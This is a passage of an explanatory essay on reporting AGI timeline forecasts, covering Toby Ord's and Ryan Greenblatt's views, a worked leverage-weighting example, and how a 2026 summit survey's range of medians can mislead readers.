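Ord says he doesn't yet know the best way to report a forecast. He thinks many audiences appreciate a frank admission of uncertainty, and he rejects the scientific habit of saying nothing until the evidence is strong, because policymakers need partial evidence when the stakes are this high. He suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This gives listeners an early and a late date without using percentages.

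Neither man cites an experiment, so the argument rests on their impressions of how friends and officials react. Researchers could easily test it by showing people the same curve as a median, an interval, three percentiles or a sentence like Ord's, and then asking what chance it gives to AGI before 2030. The best format, at least for that question, would be the one whose readers came closest to the curve's actual probability.

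### Whether an interval excuses any plan

An official who hears that experts can't say whether AI will come in one year or twenty might pick whichever date is convenient. Ord expects many ministers to do this. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because some experts think it won't. Ord thinks the mayor must do more when the range is wide, preparing both an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later. He doubts the uncertainty will clear up before the event, so he doesn't think waiting for better evidence will work either.

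This explains what a sensible official should do, but it doesn't show that intervals lead officials to do it. Wiblin remarks that some people in government already hold short or broad timelines, with almost no visible effect on what their governments do. Better reporting may not fix that, but the probability that AGI arrives before a specific plan is ready would at least be harder to dismiss than a range.

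### Whether early arrival deserves more weight

In his reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that people should hold broad distributions, but he thinks most people working on AI risk should still focus on the early part. One reason is that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later. It is also easier to design work for a world like today's, and he thinks early arrival is more dangerous, so effort there can make more difference. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at long timelines would be if it comes early. He also thinks early arrival is fairly likely, with perhaps a 25% chance of full automation of AI R&D within two and a half years and 50% within five.

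In the interview Ord agrees with nearly all of this and says he may have focused too much on the 20% loss, but he objects that it doesn't apply to everyone. A civil servant with an even chance of reaching a senior AI post by 2035 should probably keep climbing, and Yoshua Bengio, the machine-learning pioneer, should probably continue his long-term project to develop safer kinds of AI. According to the summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord's position is that the field as a whole should cover every plausible date, and individuals can specialise.

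Greenblatt's premise is also open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates the probability of each scenario from its "leverage", the difference a given strategy would make if the scenario came true. It argues that the usual case for early scenarios omits important counterarguments.

Suppose that, compared with AGI arriving in the 2030s, work is three times as effective if AGI arrives before 2030 and a third as effective if it arrives after 2040. The invented forecaster gives a 10% chance to arrival before 2030, 40% to the 2030s and 50% to after 2040. Multiplying each probability by the relative effectiveness and rescaling the results to total 100% raises the weight on the years before 2030 from 10% to about 35%. This is a reason to work on early scenarios, but the chance of AGI before 2030 is still 10%. If the forecaster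 published the rescaled weights as probabilities, a reader who applied the same multipliers would give the years before 2030 a weight of about two-thirds. Forecasters should therefore publish the probabilities and leave the weighting to the people making the decision.

Another objection is that small differences between forecasts hardly matter. *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* gives little weight to whether the chance of AGI is 30% by 2030 and 80% by 2050, or 15% and 50%. That is often right for the kind of choice between projects that Ord considers. A project due in 2030 would keep 70% of its value under the first forecast and 85% under the second, which rarely changes which project is best. But the government for which being late is four times as bad as being early would need its emergency plan before 2030 under the first forecast, and not until about 2033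 under the second.

### How a range can mislead

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey that defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036.

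The years 2031 to 2036 are a range of medians, but a reader could take them as a forecast that AGI will probably arrive in that period. Individual forecasters are far less certain than that. One commenter noted that in January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Another replied that an individual's interval and a range of medians come from different kinds of distribution, since the first describes one person's beliefs and the second describes many people's medians.

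The survey gives a rough idea of how much probability the narrow range leaves out. Of the 59 respondents, 48 also gave a year for a 25% chance, and their median answer was 2030. So a typical respondent's curve rises 25 points in the three years from 2030 to 2033, or about 8 points a year. Even if it kept rising at that rate until 2036, the five years from 2031 to 2036 would contain only about 42% of the probability. Curves usually flatten after the median, so the true share is probably lower. Respondents would therefore probably think AGI more likely to arrive outside the range that seems to summarise their view than inside it.

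The narrow range also depends on who attended the summit. For AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey, the same commenter put the middle half of 50% years at roughly 2045 to some time after 2120. The two surveys used different definitions and were separated by more than two years of rapid progress, but the commenter thought most of the gap came from asking different people. Others objected that the summit had invited people who already shared many views. If a later summit invited a more varied group, the range of medians could widen by decades even if no individual had become less certain.
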